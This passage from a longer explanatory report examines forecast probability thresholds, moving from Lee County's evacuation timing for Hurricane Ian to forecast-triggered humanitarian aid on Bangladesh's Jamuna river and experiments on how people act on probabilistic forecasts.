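| Tuesday, 1:45 p.m. | 9¼ | Order extended to parts of Zone C; county warns of 8–12 feet |
| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | 6 | Landfall forecast for 2 p.m. on Wednesday |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | – | Surge forecast raised to 12–18 feet |
| Wednesday, 3:05 p.m. | – | Landfall on Cayo Costa |

The first order came 32 hours after the forecast that seems to have met the 10% condition, and 16 hours after the 48-hour mark. The county could only estimate that mark in advance. But even Tuesday morning's estimate, which put landfall later than it occurred, would have placed the mark at 8 p.m. on Monday.

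Whether 7 a.m. was too late for the roads is a separate question that depends on the clearance time. Lee County Emergency Management's *Evacuation Clearance Times for Lee County Explained* (2015) gives this as the time from an order until the last evacuee has left the zone or reached shelter within the county. On Tuesday evening the county told residents to be in shelter by 8 p.m., three hours before the winds arrived, so 8 p.m. is a more realistic deadline than the arrival of the winds.

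| Area | Order given | Hours until 8 p.m. | Hours until the winds | Clearance time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone A | 7 a.m. | 13 | 16 | 10–10.5 hours |
| All of Zone B | 8:45 a.m. | 11¼ | 14¼ | 13–14 hours |
| Parts of Zone C | 1:45 p.m. | 6¼ | 9¼ | 19–20 hours |

By these figures, the county ordered Zone A to evacuate in time, Zone B only just before the winds, and Zone C far too late. According to the Miami Herald's timeline, the order did not cover all of Zone B until 1:45 p.m., which would have been too late for part of that zone as well.

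The clearance times are rough. They assume that everyone in a zone leaves at once, which never happens, and the county ordered out only parts of Zone C. On the other hand, they use the population of 2010, and the county had grown by 23% by 2020. If clearance time rises in proportion, Zone B needs 16 to 17 hours. (Zone A may have changed less, because the population of Fort Myers Beach fell over the same decade.)

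### The argument over the delay

The county's first defence was that the storm's track had been uncertain. Between Friday and Sunday, the forecast landfall ranged from Naples, just south of the county, to Apalachicola on the Florida Panhandle. At a briefing on Monday evening, forecasters said of a possible surge of up to 15 feet in Tampa Bay, "We have to consider this one". The forecast for Lee County remained at 4 to 7 feet. According to Planetizen's *Hurricane Ian*, county commissioner Brian Hamman complained that the national news had also focused on Tampa.

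This explains why officials were focused on the area to the north, but it is a weak reason for not acting on a 10% condition. A trigger set that low is meant for storms that will probably go somewhere else. The forecast of 4 to 7 feet for Lee County already assumed that Ian was more likely to hit Tampa Bay.

One of the critics' arguments is also weak. Planetizen repeats CNN's point that the five-day forecast put landfall five miles from where it occurred. But Ian's five-day forecasts were off by about 163 miles on average, so that one was accurate mostly by luck, and nobody could have known on Monday that it was better than the newer forecasts pointing to Tampa.

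The county also had reasons to avoid an unnecessary evacuation. Its 2015 guidance warns that every evacuation carries risk and that evacuating too many people can do as much harm as evacuating too few. A forecaster told WGCU that 20% of the six million people who evacuated for Hurricane Irma in 2017 had not needed to. In response to such experiences, Lee County had adopted a "just-in-time" protocol of waiting longer before ordering evacuations. This protocol, which is meant to reduce false alarms, conflicts with the 10% condition, which accepts many of them.

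The same guidance describes a phased approach, in which Zone A, mobile home residents and people with special medical needs leave first, perhaps in fine weather, while officials wait for better information about the other zones. Lee County Emergency Management's *Evacuation Zone C* likewise explains that Zone C leaves later so that decision-makers have more time. This is a good argument for delaying the orders for Zones B and C, but it is also a reason to order Zone A out early, because doing so gives officials time to decide about the other zones.

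John Renne, an urban planning researcher at Florida Atlantic University, thought the timing was reasonable. He told The Christian Science Monitor for its article *Evacuation orders, safety, and Florida's hurricane culture* that evacuees from elsewhere could have clogged the highways if Ian had continued towards Tampa. His concern applies mostly to people leaving the region, but the county's clearance times assume that people shelter locally, and the county had shelter space for more than 34,000 people.

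The after-action report concludes that the timing of the orders "aligned with the County's pre-existing plans". It discusses a schedule of tasks leading up to landfall but does not mention the 10% condition. Fox 4 disputed the conclusion after a seven-month investigation. The two seem to have measured the orders against different parts of the county's planning. The order for Zone A was compatible with the published clearance times, but it missed both the 48-hour mark and the surge condition as journalists reported them. The report recommends that the county consider telling the public in advance about the timing and thresholds that could lead to an evacuation order.

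### What the death records can show

Medical examiners attributed 144 deaths in Florida to the storm, 72 of them in Lee County, according to WINK News' *Lee County releases self eval related to Ian* (2023). The National Hurricane Center counted 41 deaths from storm surge, 36 of them in the county. These 36 are the deaths an earlier evacuation would most plausibly have reduced. The centre also counted 90 indirect deaths across the United States, from causes such as heart attacks, accidents during power cuts and lack of timely medical care. Evacuation might have prevented some of those, but not deaths from falls during the clean-up.

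The records give the cause and place of death. They do not show how many of the 36 would have left if the order had come on Monday. Some may have had 13 hours' notice and decided to stay, while others, particularly older people who needed help, may have run out of time. Brian Wolshon, an evacuation researcher quoted by WUSF (2022), expected later studies to ask why so many people stayed and whether officials could have warned them earlier or more effectively. (Laboratory studies of evacuation decisions bear on part of this.)

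Comparing counties doesn't settle the question either, because the highest water came ashore in Lee County. Counties to the north gave their orders a day or more earlier, but they were on the side of the storm where the wind blew offshore, and most of the surge sensors around Port Charlotte and Englewood stayed dry. Collier County, to the south, ordered its Zone A to leave at 3:45 p.m. on Tuesday, almost nine hours after Lee County's first order. It had at most five surge deaths, since only five of the 41 occurred outside Lee County.

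Shelter use and traffic also leave it unclear whether an earlier order would have helped. The county had ordered about 452,000 people to leave, but on Tuesday its shelters were only 18% full, and the county noted few traffic problems. Everyone who wanted to leave may have had time to do so, in which case an earlier order would have made little difference. But the roads would also have been quiet if many residents had not yet taken the threat seriously, and another day of warnings might have persuaded some of them. Many evacuees also stay with friends or in hotels, so the shelter figures do not show how many people left.

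### Waiting for a better forecast

Waiting improves the forecast but leaves people less time to evacuate. For Ian, the average error in the predicted position of the storm's centre fell from 127 miles three days ahead to 78 miles two days ahead, 37 miles one day ahead and 21 miles 12 hours ahead.

The cost-loss rule can be extended to include this, with p, C and L as in the levee town. Suppose that an evacuation ordered now would get everyone out. If the county waits instead, the next forecast will settle whether the surge is coming, but a share *m* of the people at risk will no longer be able to escape. Acting now costs C. Waiting costs nothing if the surge misses, and C + mL if it comes, so waiting is cheaper on average when

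p < C / (C + mL)

With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, the county should evacuate at once only above these probabilities:

| Share who could no longer escape | Probability needed to act now |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

The just-in-time approach had a rational basis, because a county can reasonably wait at probabilities well above 10% if a late order would still get nearly everyone out. A fixed 10% trigger is right when waiting would strand almost everybody, or when no better forecast will arrive in time.

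The calculation overstates the value of waiting, however, because it assumes that the next forecast removes all doubt. The surge forecast for Lee County rose in stages. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Ian Tropical Cyclone Update* (2022) gave the highest figure, 12 to 18 feet, at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. That morning, Lee County Emergency Management (2022) was telling residents that the roads were no longer safe and that they should shelter where they were.

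The deadline can also move. Between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. on Tuesday, the forecast landfall moved up from 8 p.m. to 2 p.m. on Wednesday. In those six hours, the time left before landfall fell by twelve hours, from 33 to 21. A county that waits until the last moment its clearance time allows has no spare time if the forecast changes like this.

Based on the clearance times, an evacuation finishing by 8 p.m. on Tuesday had to start by about 9:30 a.m. for Zone A, 6 a.m. for Zone B and midnight for Zone C. Since few people pack and leave in the middle of the night, the last good opportunity to order Zones B and C to evacuate was probably Monday evening, when the forecast for the county was still 4 to 7 feet.

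Residents who want to leave the region altogether have almost no time to wait. The county's 2015 guidance allows up to 89 hours for leaving, so for Ian they would have had to start at about 6 a.m. on Saturday. By then, Ian had been a tropical storm for only ten hours and was still south-east of Jamaica.

An abstract for a conference this October, *Incorporating Forecast and Public Response Uncertainty in Agency Timing Decisions* (Georgakakos, 2026), describes a method for estimating the most effective time to issue an evacuation statement before a flood. The method runs many simulations using surveys of how American communities respond to warnings and the known errors of probabilistic forecasts. An agency could repeat the calculation as new forecasts arrive.

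In the initial results, the best time to issue the statement depends heavily on how long the evacuation takes and on the probability at which the agency has decided to act. An agency can wait longer if the forecast is specific about when the flood will arrive. An agency that plans for a bad outcome instead of the average one should issue the statement earlier as the event approaches. The work is theoretical and the abstract gives no figures for a real evacuation, but an agency using the method would have to write down its required probability and its clearance time together, whereas Lee County had published the two kinds of number in separate documents.

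The county replaced its emergency plan in December 2024. Lee County (2024) describes the new plan as "general guidelines" that emergency personnel can modify as appropriate. Under a plan of this kind, officials can still wait after a trigger is met, whereas some humanitarian agencies have agreed on triggers that release money automatically.

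## Humanitarian aid released by a forecast

In *forecast-based financing*, an aid agency and its donors agree before the season starts on an action level, a required probability, a lead time, a list of actions and a budget. When a forecast meets the trigger, the money is released without a new debate. The Red Cross and Red Crescent societies call such a plan an *early action protocol*, and the United Nations calls it an *anticipatory action framework*.

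*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) proposed the system because early warnings rarely led to any funding. Famine struck southern Somalia in 2011 after eleven months of warnings. Donors had covered only 47% of the international appeal during several months of urgent warnings, but they exceeded the original request within two months of the famine declaration. By then conditions had worsened so much that the agencies nearly doubled the request. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues blame the lack of early funding on donors' reluctance to pay for a disaster that might not happen and officials' fear of acting "in vain".

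The approach has since become fairly common. The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF, 2025) reports committing $124.7 million to 25 frameworks in 20 countries. In January 2026 it released $5 million in Niger as flood risk rose, according to the Anticipation Hub.

### Choosing the harmful level

Designers of a trigger start from damage. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, describes this process for the Jamuna, as Bangladeshis call the lower Brahmaputra. A 2015 survey measured the height of yards, wells, toilets and floors in villages in Bogra district. Residents said they had to leave once water rose above the house floor, about half a metre above the yard. That corresponds to 1.0 m above the government's "danger level", or 20.5 m at the Bahadurabad gauge. Records from 1964 to 2020 suggest the river reaches this height about once in ten years.

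The national flood centre's five-day forecast has an average error of 15 to 30 cm, so the designers lowered the trigger by 15 cm, to 20.35 m. The forecast gives a single water level and the plan attaches no probability to it, but we can estimate one from the margin. If errors are normally distributed around the forecast, a forecast of exactly 20.35 m means a 16% chance of passing 20.5 m with a standard deviation of 15 cm, or 31% with a standard deviation of 30 cm. Hassan found that forecasts four to five days ahead were about 30 to 40 cm too low. If that bias is regular, the chance is roughly 70% or more.

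### Testing old forecasts

When a forecast does include a probability, designers can work out what would have happened under several possible triggers. The table uses invented counts for a river with 10 harmful floods in 40 years. Each activation costs $2 million and averts $5 million of losses if a flood follows.

| Required probability | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Activations followed by a flood | Net saving over 40 years |
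|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 9 | 1 | 50% | $9 million |
| 40% | 7 | 3 | 3 | 70% | $15 million |
| 60% | 5 | 1 | 5 | 83% | $13 million |
| 80% | 2 | 0 | 8 | 100% | $6 million |

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues consider a trigger worthwhile if the losses it averts exceed what the agency spends. With *a* hits and *b* false alarms, the condition simplifies to

L × a > C × (a + b) + ΔC × b

where C and L are the cost and averted loss from the cost-loss rule, and ΔC is any extra cost of a false alarm, such as returning supplies to a warehouse or losing people's trust. Dividing by the number of activations shows that the share followed by a flood must be greater than (C + ΔC) / (L + ΔC). If ΔC is zero, this is the cost-loss ratio, here 0.4.

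All four triggers in the table pass this test, so it cannot show which is best. The test also averages over all activations, which can hide some that cost more than the losses they avert. Lowering the required probability from 40% to 20% adds eight activations, which cost $16 million and avert only $10 million of losses. Designers should therefore apply the ratio to the activations that each lower threshold adds.

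Donors may still refuse the 40% trigger, which saves the most, because three in ten of its activations are false alarms. A donor who tolerates no more than one in five would insist on the 60% trigger, which saves $2 million less over the 40 years. During a trial of an extreme rainfall alert in England and Wales, emergency responders also said they could do little more than raise awareness if fewer than 70% of alerts were correct. In the areas studied, flooding followed only 9 of 36 advisories.

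If false alarms harm an agency's reputation, the designers can include that harm in ΔC. At $1 million per false alarm, the 40% and 60% triggers each save $12 million, and the 20% trigger saves nothing. This is better than demanding fewer false alarms, because the donor has to say how much avoiding one is worth.

The same counts determine the size of the fund. At a required probability of 40%, the agency needs an average of $500,000 a year, and at 20% it needs $900,000. But the counts are small, and seven hits in ten activations are compatible with a true share of hits from about 35% to 93%.

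### The Bangladesh activation of July 2020

The written plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), had two triggers for the Jamuna. The *readiness trigger* was met when a forecast ten days ahead gave a more than 50% chance that the flow at Bahadurabad would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days. This forecast could come from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a worldwide model, or from a national model. The *action trigger* was met when the national five-day forecast showed the water level reaching 20.35 m. Agencies could spend money on preparations after the readiness trigger, but the whole budget only after the action trigger. Checking recipients' details costs little, so it makes sense to start doing so on a less certain forecast.

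The Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), tested both models against floods since 1987, and the agencies revised their thresholds. Hassan lists five years that met the readiness condition and five that met the action condition, but only 1988 and 2019 met both. In 1995, 2003 and 2004, agencies would have prepared for a flood that stayed below the action level. In 2013, 2016 and 2017, the river reached that level without a readiness signal. The plan allowed for missed readiness signals by letting the action trigger release the money on its own.

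Two matches in five are compatible with a true match rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. According to Hassan, the test also compared the model's river flow with water levels at the gauge, so it doesn't seem to show how often a 50% forecast made ten days ahead comes true.

The UN's emergency relief coordinator approved the plan in advance on 26 June 2020, and the agencies needed it almost at once.

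| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | GloFAS forecast meets the readiness trigger; CERF makes its allocation within four hours |
| 11 July | Five-day forecast puts the river above 20.35 m on 15 July, meeting the action trigger |
| 14 July | River crosses 20.35 m, a day early; first cash payments |
| 16 July | River peaks at 20.79 m |
| 30 July | Last cash payments |

CERF released $5.2 million, its fastest allocation since it was created in 2005. The readiness trigger came on a Saturday, when the national forecast showed the river falling over the next five days. Officials who were free to choose might well have waited until Monday, or until the two forecasts agreed. The plan let the UN's senior official in the country call a coordination meeting, but the agencies did not have to wait for it.

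The process still involved some judgement. The river had already crossed 20.35 m on 29 June and stayed above it for 39 hours. According to Hassan, this did not count because the forecast had to show at least 72 hours above the level, but the action trigger in the written plan has no minimum duration. On 11 July the five-day forecast did not extend far enough to show whether the river would stay high for three days, so the monitoring team consulted other models.

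The money was also available before the agencies could find enough people to give it to. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, was meant to pay 55,500 households but paid 23,434. Staff had to confirm recipients by phone during the pandemic, and had contracted only one of sixteen mobile payment companies, bKash. Even so, the payments came much earlier than in 2019, when CERF-funded cash reached people 100 days after the peak.

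### What the cash achieved

*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the payments, which were worth about $53 each, or two weeks of food. Recipients were not chosen at random. The money was sent only through bKash, so households on the same lists and in the same villages that had no active bKash account were left out, and the researchers used them as the comparison group. Ten to twelve weeks after the payments, they surveyed 6,803 households selected for the cash and 2,235 others by phone. The first row below comes from a survey of a smaller sample in December.

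| Outcome | Without cash | Estimated effect of cash |
|---|---|---|
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | −18 percentage points |
| Household took some action to prepare | 53% | +6 points |
| Household moved its livestock | 17% | +4 points |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.03 | +0.38 |

The effect on hunger is by far the largest, but the estimate relies on the recollections of about 1,400 households five months later. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, put the reduction at 36%, and the published article puts it at 62%. By December the gains in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in the paid households were eating better.

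The two groups were similar in most characteristics the researchers could check, but households that received cash had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no data on income or wealth before the flood. People who keep a payment account active may also be better organised in other ways. The estimates for meals and life satisfaction were similar among respondents with no schooling, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out such differences. Disappointment among people who saw their neighbours paid could also explain some of the difference in life satisfaction.

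A bigger limitation is that no group received the same cash just after the flood. The study therefore compares early cash with no cash, and can't show how much of the benefit came from acting on a forecast. Timing could matter because some uses of the cash, such as moving goats to safety, only help before the flood, and there is some indirect evidence that it did. Among households paid on 14 July, those with more time before their local flood peak had slightly better results for children's meals and life satisfaction, but the differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

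The payment may also have helped partly by acting as a warning. Only 60% of the comparison group had received any early warning, and households that got the cash were slightly more likely to report receiving one. If the warning helped more than the money did, a text message could have provided most of the benefit for much less money.

### A weak flood and a missed typhoon

The Red Crescent's protocol for the same river nearly produced a false alarm a few weeks earlier. In *Forecast-based early action triggered* (2020), the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society announced that it had activated the protocol, with a budget of 234,803 Swiss francs to help 3,300 people. The GloFAS forecast of 24 June had given at least a 50% chance that a once-in-ten-years flood would arrive by 2 July and last three days. The river peaked on 30 June at 20.35 m, below the 20.5 m level for such a flood in the long record.

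Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on the period used to judge the forecast. The forecast was wrong about the first week of July, but a severe flood came two weeks later, and anything families had bought or reinforced by then could still have helped them. Designers have to choose this period before they can count hits and false alarms, and a longer period will make the same forecasts look better.

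Clearer false alarms occurred before automatic triggers existed. Forecasters linked the 1998 El Niño to a likely drought in southern Africa, so farmers there planted less. The drought did not come, and the farmers lost part of a harvest. By contrast, a family that receives cash before a forecast flood keeps the money even if the flood never comes.

The missed disaster was Typhoon Man-yi, which struck the Philippines in November 2024. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA's anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response* reports that the storm met the readiness trigger on 13 November but had not met the action trigger by 72 hours before landfall, the lead time agencies needed to carry out their plans. CERF instead used parts of the plan for a rapid response.

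When the lead time is fixed, a correct forecast can come too late to trigger aid. A shorter lead time allows more accurate forecasts but leaves less time to act, the same trade-off as in Lee County. After several storms that year, OCHA refined the regional triggers in the Philippines and added others based on observations.

### Arguments over automatic triggers

The clearest advantage of an automatic trigger is speed. The other advantage is that nobody has to defend a false alarm personally, because the donors accepted in advance that some would happen. In the British rainfall trial, 86% of responders found the alerts useful, but only 59% said they had acted on them. Lee County's officials also had a written condition, but they could decide whether to follow it.

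The case is strongest for cash because families can still use the money if no flood comes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a payment costs $60 including delivery and is worth $90 to a family before a flood but $50 at any other time. Paying is then worthwhile if the probability of a flood is above 25%. If the payment were worth nothing without a flood, that threshold would rise to 67%. However, money spent on a false alarm is not available for the next flood. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025), from the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, lists false activations among the risks to the financial sustainability of its simplified protocols.

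A more serious objection is *basis risk*, the risk that the quantity in the trigger doesn't match the harm people suffer. Bahadurabad is one gauge on a long river. In 2020 the water stayed more than 1 m above the local danger level for eight days at Bahadurabad, one day at Chilmari and not at all at Sirajganj. The 2020 peak at Bahadurabad was 37 cm lower than the 2019 peak, but Hassan judges that the impact was greater, possibly because the flood lasted longer and reached new areas.

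Agencies also need to know which places to help. The tool that selected areas for aid on 11 July flagged 133 *unions*, the smallest local government areas. The national centre's flood map for 15 July put 129 above the same damage limit. The totals are close, but the tool flagged 55 unions in Jamalpur district and 24 in Kurigram, while the map showed 39 and 41. Both results came from models, so comparing them can't show which was right. A survey found that 81% of recipients considered themselves severely affected and another 18% slightly affected, so the flood had spared few of the people who received aid. The survey doesn't show how many flooded households the tool left out.

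Triggers can also go out of date. The once-in-ten-years water level at Bahadurabad is 20.5 m when calculated from the full record but 20.7 m when calculated from the years since 1991, perhaps because of climate change or silt in the channel. The river passed 20.35 m in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. If $5.2 million had been released in each of those four years, the average cost would have been about $4.2 million a year, compared with $0.5 million for one release a decade. A donor who had budgeted for a rare disaster would soon have run out of money. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Future-fit anticipatory action* gives the example of Cyclone Idai, which hit Mozambique in 2019 and far exceeded what the country's systems were designed for.

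A change in the forecast model can have the opposite effect. The readiness trigger uses a flow of 100,000 cubic metres a second, which GloFAS produces once every five years on average. Hassan's table of water levels and flows at the gauge lists 98,600 as a once-in-fifty-years flow. The trigger therefore works only with the version of the model used to set it. Hassan recommends adjusting GloFAS to match the measured flows. If its developers did so and nobody changed the threshold, the trigger would hardly ever be met.

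None of this requires officials to take back the decision during a flood, when delay does the most harm. Whenever the model or the river changes, the agencies can rerun the test on past floods and agree on a new threshold before the next season, though they would still have only a handful of past floods to work from. The Jamuna framework has remained in use, and ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory Action Activation Bangladesh, July 2024* describes another release of aid four days before a flood.

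## Experiments in which people had to decide yes or no

Unlike the aid agencies in Bangladesh, most people who use forecasts have not agreed on a trigger in advance, so they have to read a number and decide whether to act. Researchers have tested whether people decide better when the forecast includes its uncertainty, usually judging the decisions by the cost-loss rule. Under that rule, a good decision is the one that costs the least on average, even if it turns out badly on the day.

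### Salting the roads

In the best-known task, the participant runs road maintenance for a town in winter and decides each evening whether to salt the roads. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues devised the original version in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. Psychologists at the University of Washington then adapted it for *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) and for a doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014).

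In the first experiment in the thesis, 304 introductory psychology students decided whether to salt on each of 120 simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to 32°F (0°C) or below, they lost $6,000. The cost-loss ratio was therefore one-sixth, so it paid to salt when the chance of frost was at least 17%. Students who played well earned about $5 to $10 in real money.

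Everyone saw the expected overnight low, and one group saw only that. A second group also saw the chance of frost as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The fourth group had a computer aid that recommended salting whenever the chance of frost was 17% or more. On half of the nights the forecasts had an average error of 3.3°F, and on the other half the average error was twice as large.

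The table gives the average loss per night compared with the best possible decisions, for the 150 participants who received the more accurate forecasts first. The last row is calculated from the thesis's figures.

| Forecast | Loss, accurate forecasts | Loss, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
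| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |
| (Salting every night) | $76 | $0 | – |

Probabilities improved both decisions and trust. Over both halves, participants given probabilities did better than those given only temperatures by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect for this kind of experiment. Probabilities also helped more when the forecasts were poor. When the errors doubled, participants with probabilities correctly salted more often, while those with only temperatures salted less often.

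The benefit disappeared among the 134 participants who had the inaccurate forecasts first. The four groups did about equally badly with those forecasts. When the forecasts improved, all four still lost between $165 and $179 a night, and they no longer differed significantly in trust either. A weather service that adds probabilities after a run of bad forecasts might therefore gain little from them, at least at first.

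The decisions were also poor in absolute terms. Someone who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have lost less than the average participant in any group. The payment rules may partly explain this. Salting every night left a balance of exactly $24,000, and participants earned cash only above that amount, so they would earn nothing by always salting and lose no real money if a gamble failed.

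### Probabilities just above the threshold

The percentages improved decisions on some nights and worsened them on others. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, salting was the right choice, but participants given percentages failed to salt on 65% of those nights, compared with 51% for participants given only temperatures. When the chance was between 10% and 16%, salting was a waste, and participants given percentages salted on only 10% of nights, compared with 30% for the others. The percentages mostly made people less willing to salt on either kind of night, and only slightly better at telling the two apart.

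These mistakes cost little, because at a 20% chance of frost, leaving the roads bare costs $1,200 on average, only $200 more than salting. People who used the percentages saved more on nights when frost was much more likely, so they came out ahead overall.

When asked afterwards how they had decided, 20 of the 77 participants who saw percentages mentioned a probability threshold. Their thresholds averaged 31%, which would have been right if the penalty had been about $3,300 instead of $6,000. Only two of the 155 people who saw a percentage or a frequency described weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. Among those who saw only temperatures, the average threshold was 34°F, about two degrees above freezing.

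### Advice and false alarms

The computer always recommended the best possible decision, yet participants who received its advice did no better than those given only a temperature. On average, they followed the advice for three nights before first ignoring it. LeClerc suspected that false alarms were the reason. On the 60 nights with accurate forecasts, the computer recommended salting 42 times, and on 25 of those nights the temperature stayed above freezing.

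In a second experiment with 169 people, some read how the aid calculated its threshold and others read why following it would be beneficial in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved decisions or trust.

A third experiment, with 178 people, combined advice with a probability. Participants made much better decisions than those given only a temperature, by about one standard deviation when the probability was a percentage and 0.7 when it was a frequency. But near the threshold, participants with advice and a percentage failed to salt on 60% of the nights when they should have, against 55% for those with neither. The experiment also had no group with a probability but no advice, so it can't show what the advice added. The results therefore don't really support LeClerc's conclusion that the combination kept the benefits of both, including a greater willingness to act at low probabilities.

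LeClerc then varied the number of false alarms directly. With a new penalty of $5,000, the right threshold was 20%, and the aid used a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. If people ignore an aid that raises too many false alarms, a threshold above 20% could in theory lead to better decisions, even though the advice itself is worse.

| Change to the advice | Average cost per night | Trust (1 to 6) |
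|---|---|---|
| None (advice at 20%) | $1,050 | 2.4 |
| Threshold raised to 30% | $1,033 | 2.7 |
| Probability added, threshold still 20% | $991 | 2.8 |

Raising the threshold made no statistically significant difference. Adding the probability saved $59 a night, an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. People also followed the advice more often, though the gain in trust was too small to be certain. An agency worried that false alarms will lead people to ignore its warnings would therefore probably do better to publish the probability than to raise its threshold.

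PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that participants were less likely to follow the advice when 68% of the warnings were false than when 64% were. But the experiment only covered false alarm rates from 53% to 68%. A 10% trigger like Lee County's can produce a higher rate, and the experiment does not show how people would respond to that.

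Trust also predicted behaviour poorly. The groups that received advice only at 40% reported the most trust on average, but their decisions agreed with the advice no more often than those of people who never saw it.

### The flood-gate game

Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013), in *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?*, analysed the answers of 98 people who played a similar game at a session of a geoscience conference, most of them researchers and professionals in flood forecasting or related fields. Each player started with 30,000 tokens and controlled a gate that could divert a river away from a town. Opening the gate cost 2,000 tokens in compensation to farmers. If the gate was closed and the river passed 3.9 m, the player lost 7,000 tokens. Under the cost-loss rule, players should open the gate when the chance of a flood is above 29%.

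The participants played six rounds with forecasts that gave the expected water level, an error band and the probability of a flood. They then played six more rounds with the same forecasts in a different order, without the probabilities and mostly without the error bands.

| Expected level | Chance of flood | Cheaper choice on average | Opened, with probability | Opened, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
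| 3.52 m | 24% | keep closed | 44% | 10% |
| 3.58 m | 20% | keep closed | 24% | 12% |
| 3.71 m | 13% | keep closed | 7% | 62% |
| 3.81 m | 10% | keep closed | 6% | 83% |
| 3.89 m | 48% | open | 79% | 86% |
| 3.94 m | 53% | open | at least 71% | at least 86% |

When players weren't given probabilities, they opened the gate more often as the expected level got closer to 3.9 m, so most of them opened it at 3.71 m and 3.81 m even though those forecasts were precise and a flood was unlikely. With probabilities, most followed the cost-loss rule in all six cases.

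Ramos and colleagues instead judged the decisions by their outcomes. By that standard, the majority was wrong to open the gate at 3.89 m, because no flood came, and wrong to keep it closed at 3.58 m, because one did. This seems too harsh, since nobody could have known either outcome. The standard also affects the size of the result. Players ended the second game with 3,000 fewer tokens on average, and 72 of the 98 did worse than in the first. For the five forecasts with exact figures, the difference in actual losses was about 2,700 tokens. Scoring the same decisions by the stated probabilities reduces it to about 1,300. Roughly half of the measured benefit therefore came from which forecasts happened to end in a flood.

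Even the smaller figure may be too high, because everyone played with probabilities first. The first game ended with two floods and the second began with another. Of the 86 players who kept the gate closed in that round, 72 opened it in the next, when the forecast was 3.81 m. They may have opened it because the forecast gave no probability, or because they had just lost 7,000 tokens. The players had no real money at stake in either game.

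### Ranges in a national survey

Morss, Lazo and Demuth, in *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making*, put similar questions to a much broader group. Their online survey in November 2006 reached about 1,500 people from every American state. Some imagined managing a reservoir that would flood a town if at least 4 inches of rain fell, and others imagined growing fruit that a frost would ruin. The damage was $100,000 in both cases, and protection cost either $10,000 or $20,000. Each person saw nine forecasts in random order and decided for each whether to pay for protection. They received no feedback and no payment that depended on their answers.

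Most people treated single-value forecasts as uncertain without being told to. When the forecast low was 33°F, one degree above the damage level, 72% chose to protect the fruit, and 35% still did when it was 35°F.

Replacing a single value with a range made little difference overall. The reservoir managers saw "3 inches", "2 to 4 inches" and "1 to 5 inches", and the fruit growers saw equivalent temperature forecasts. Across both groups, 59% gave the same answer to all three forecasts. Morss and colleagues suggest that people had already assumed a range of about that size around the single value, or that some paid as much attention to the harmless end of the range as to the dangerous one.

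A range such as "2 to 4 inches" also omits how often the rain will fall outside those limits, which people need to know to make a yes-or-no decision. If the errors are normally distributed and the range covers 90% of outcomes, the chance of more than 4 inches is 5%, and spending $10,000 on protection is not worthwhile. If the range covers only half of the outcomes, the chance is 25% and protection is clearly worthwhile. Even a careful reader could not tell from the range alone which case applies.

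People used the chance of reaching the damage level more consistently. As it rose from 5% to 40%, 85% of respondents either gave the same answer throughout or switched once from no to yes. Doubling the price of protection hardly changed the answers. Even at the higher price, protection at a 20% chance cost no more on average than doing nothing, yet 59% of respondents waited until 40% or never chose to act. Respondents evidently understood which probabilities were higher, but few compared the probability with the costs.

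These results are preliminary. Morss and colleagues also removed 232 people who had given the same answer to all nine forecasts, because they might not have understood the task. Of these, 183 had always refused to act, so the remaining sample is probably somewhat more willing to act than the public.

### County emergency managers

In *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues tested whether emergency managers handle probabilities better than students do. They surveyed 231 county emergency managers in 29 American states, about 17% of those invited. Most had at least ten years of experience. Each answered hypothetical questions about floods, and the survey software randomly chose which wording they saw.

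In one question about a seasonal forecast for a community of 1,000 homes, managers rated how likely they were to activate a costly emergency plan, from 1 to 7. The table shows the share who chose 5 or more.

| Wording | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| "1 out of every 10", "9 out of every 10" | 68% | 69% |
| "0.1 probability", "0.9 probability" | 39% | 53% |

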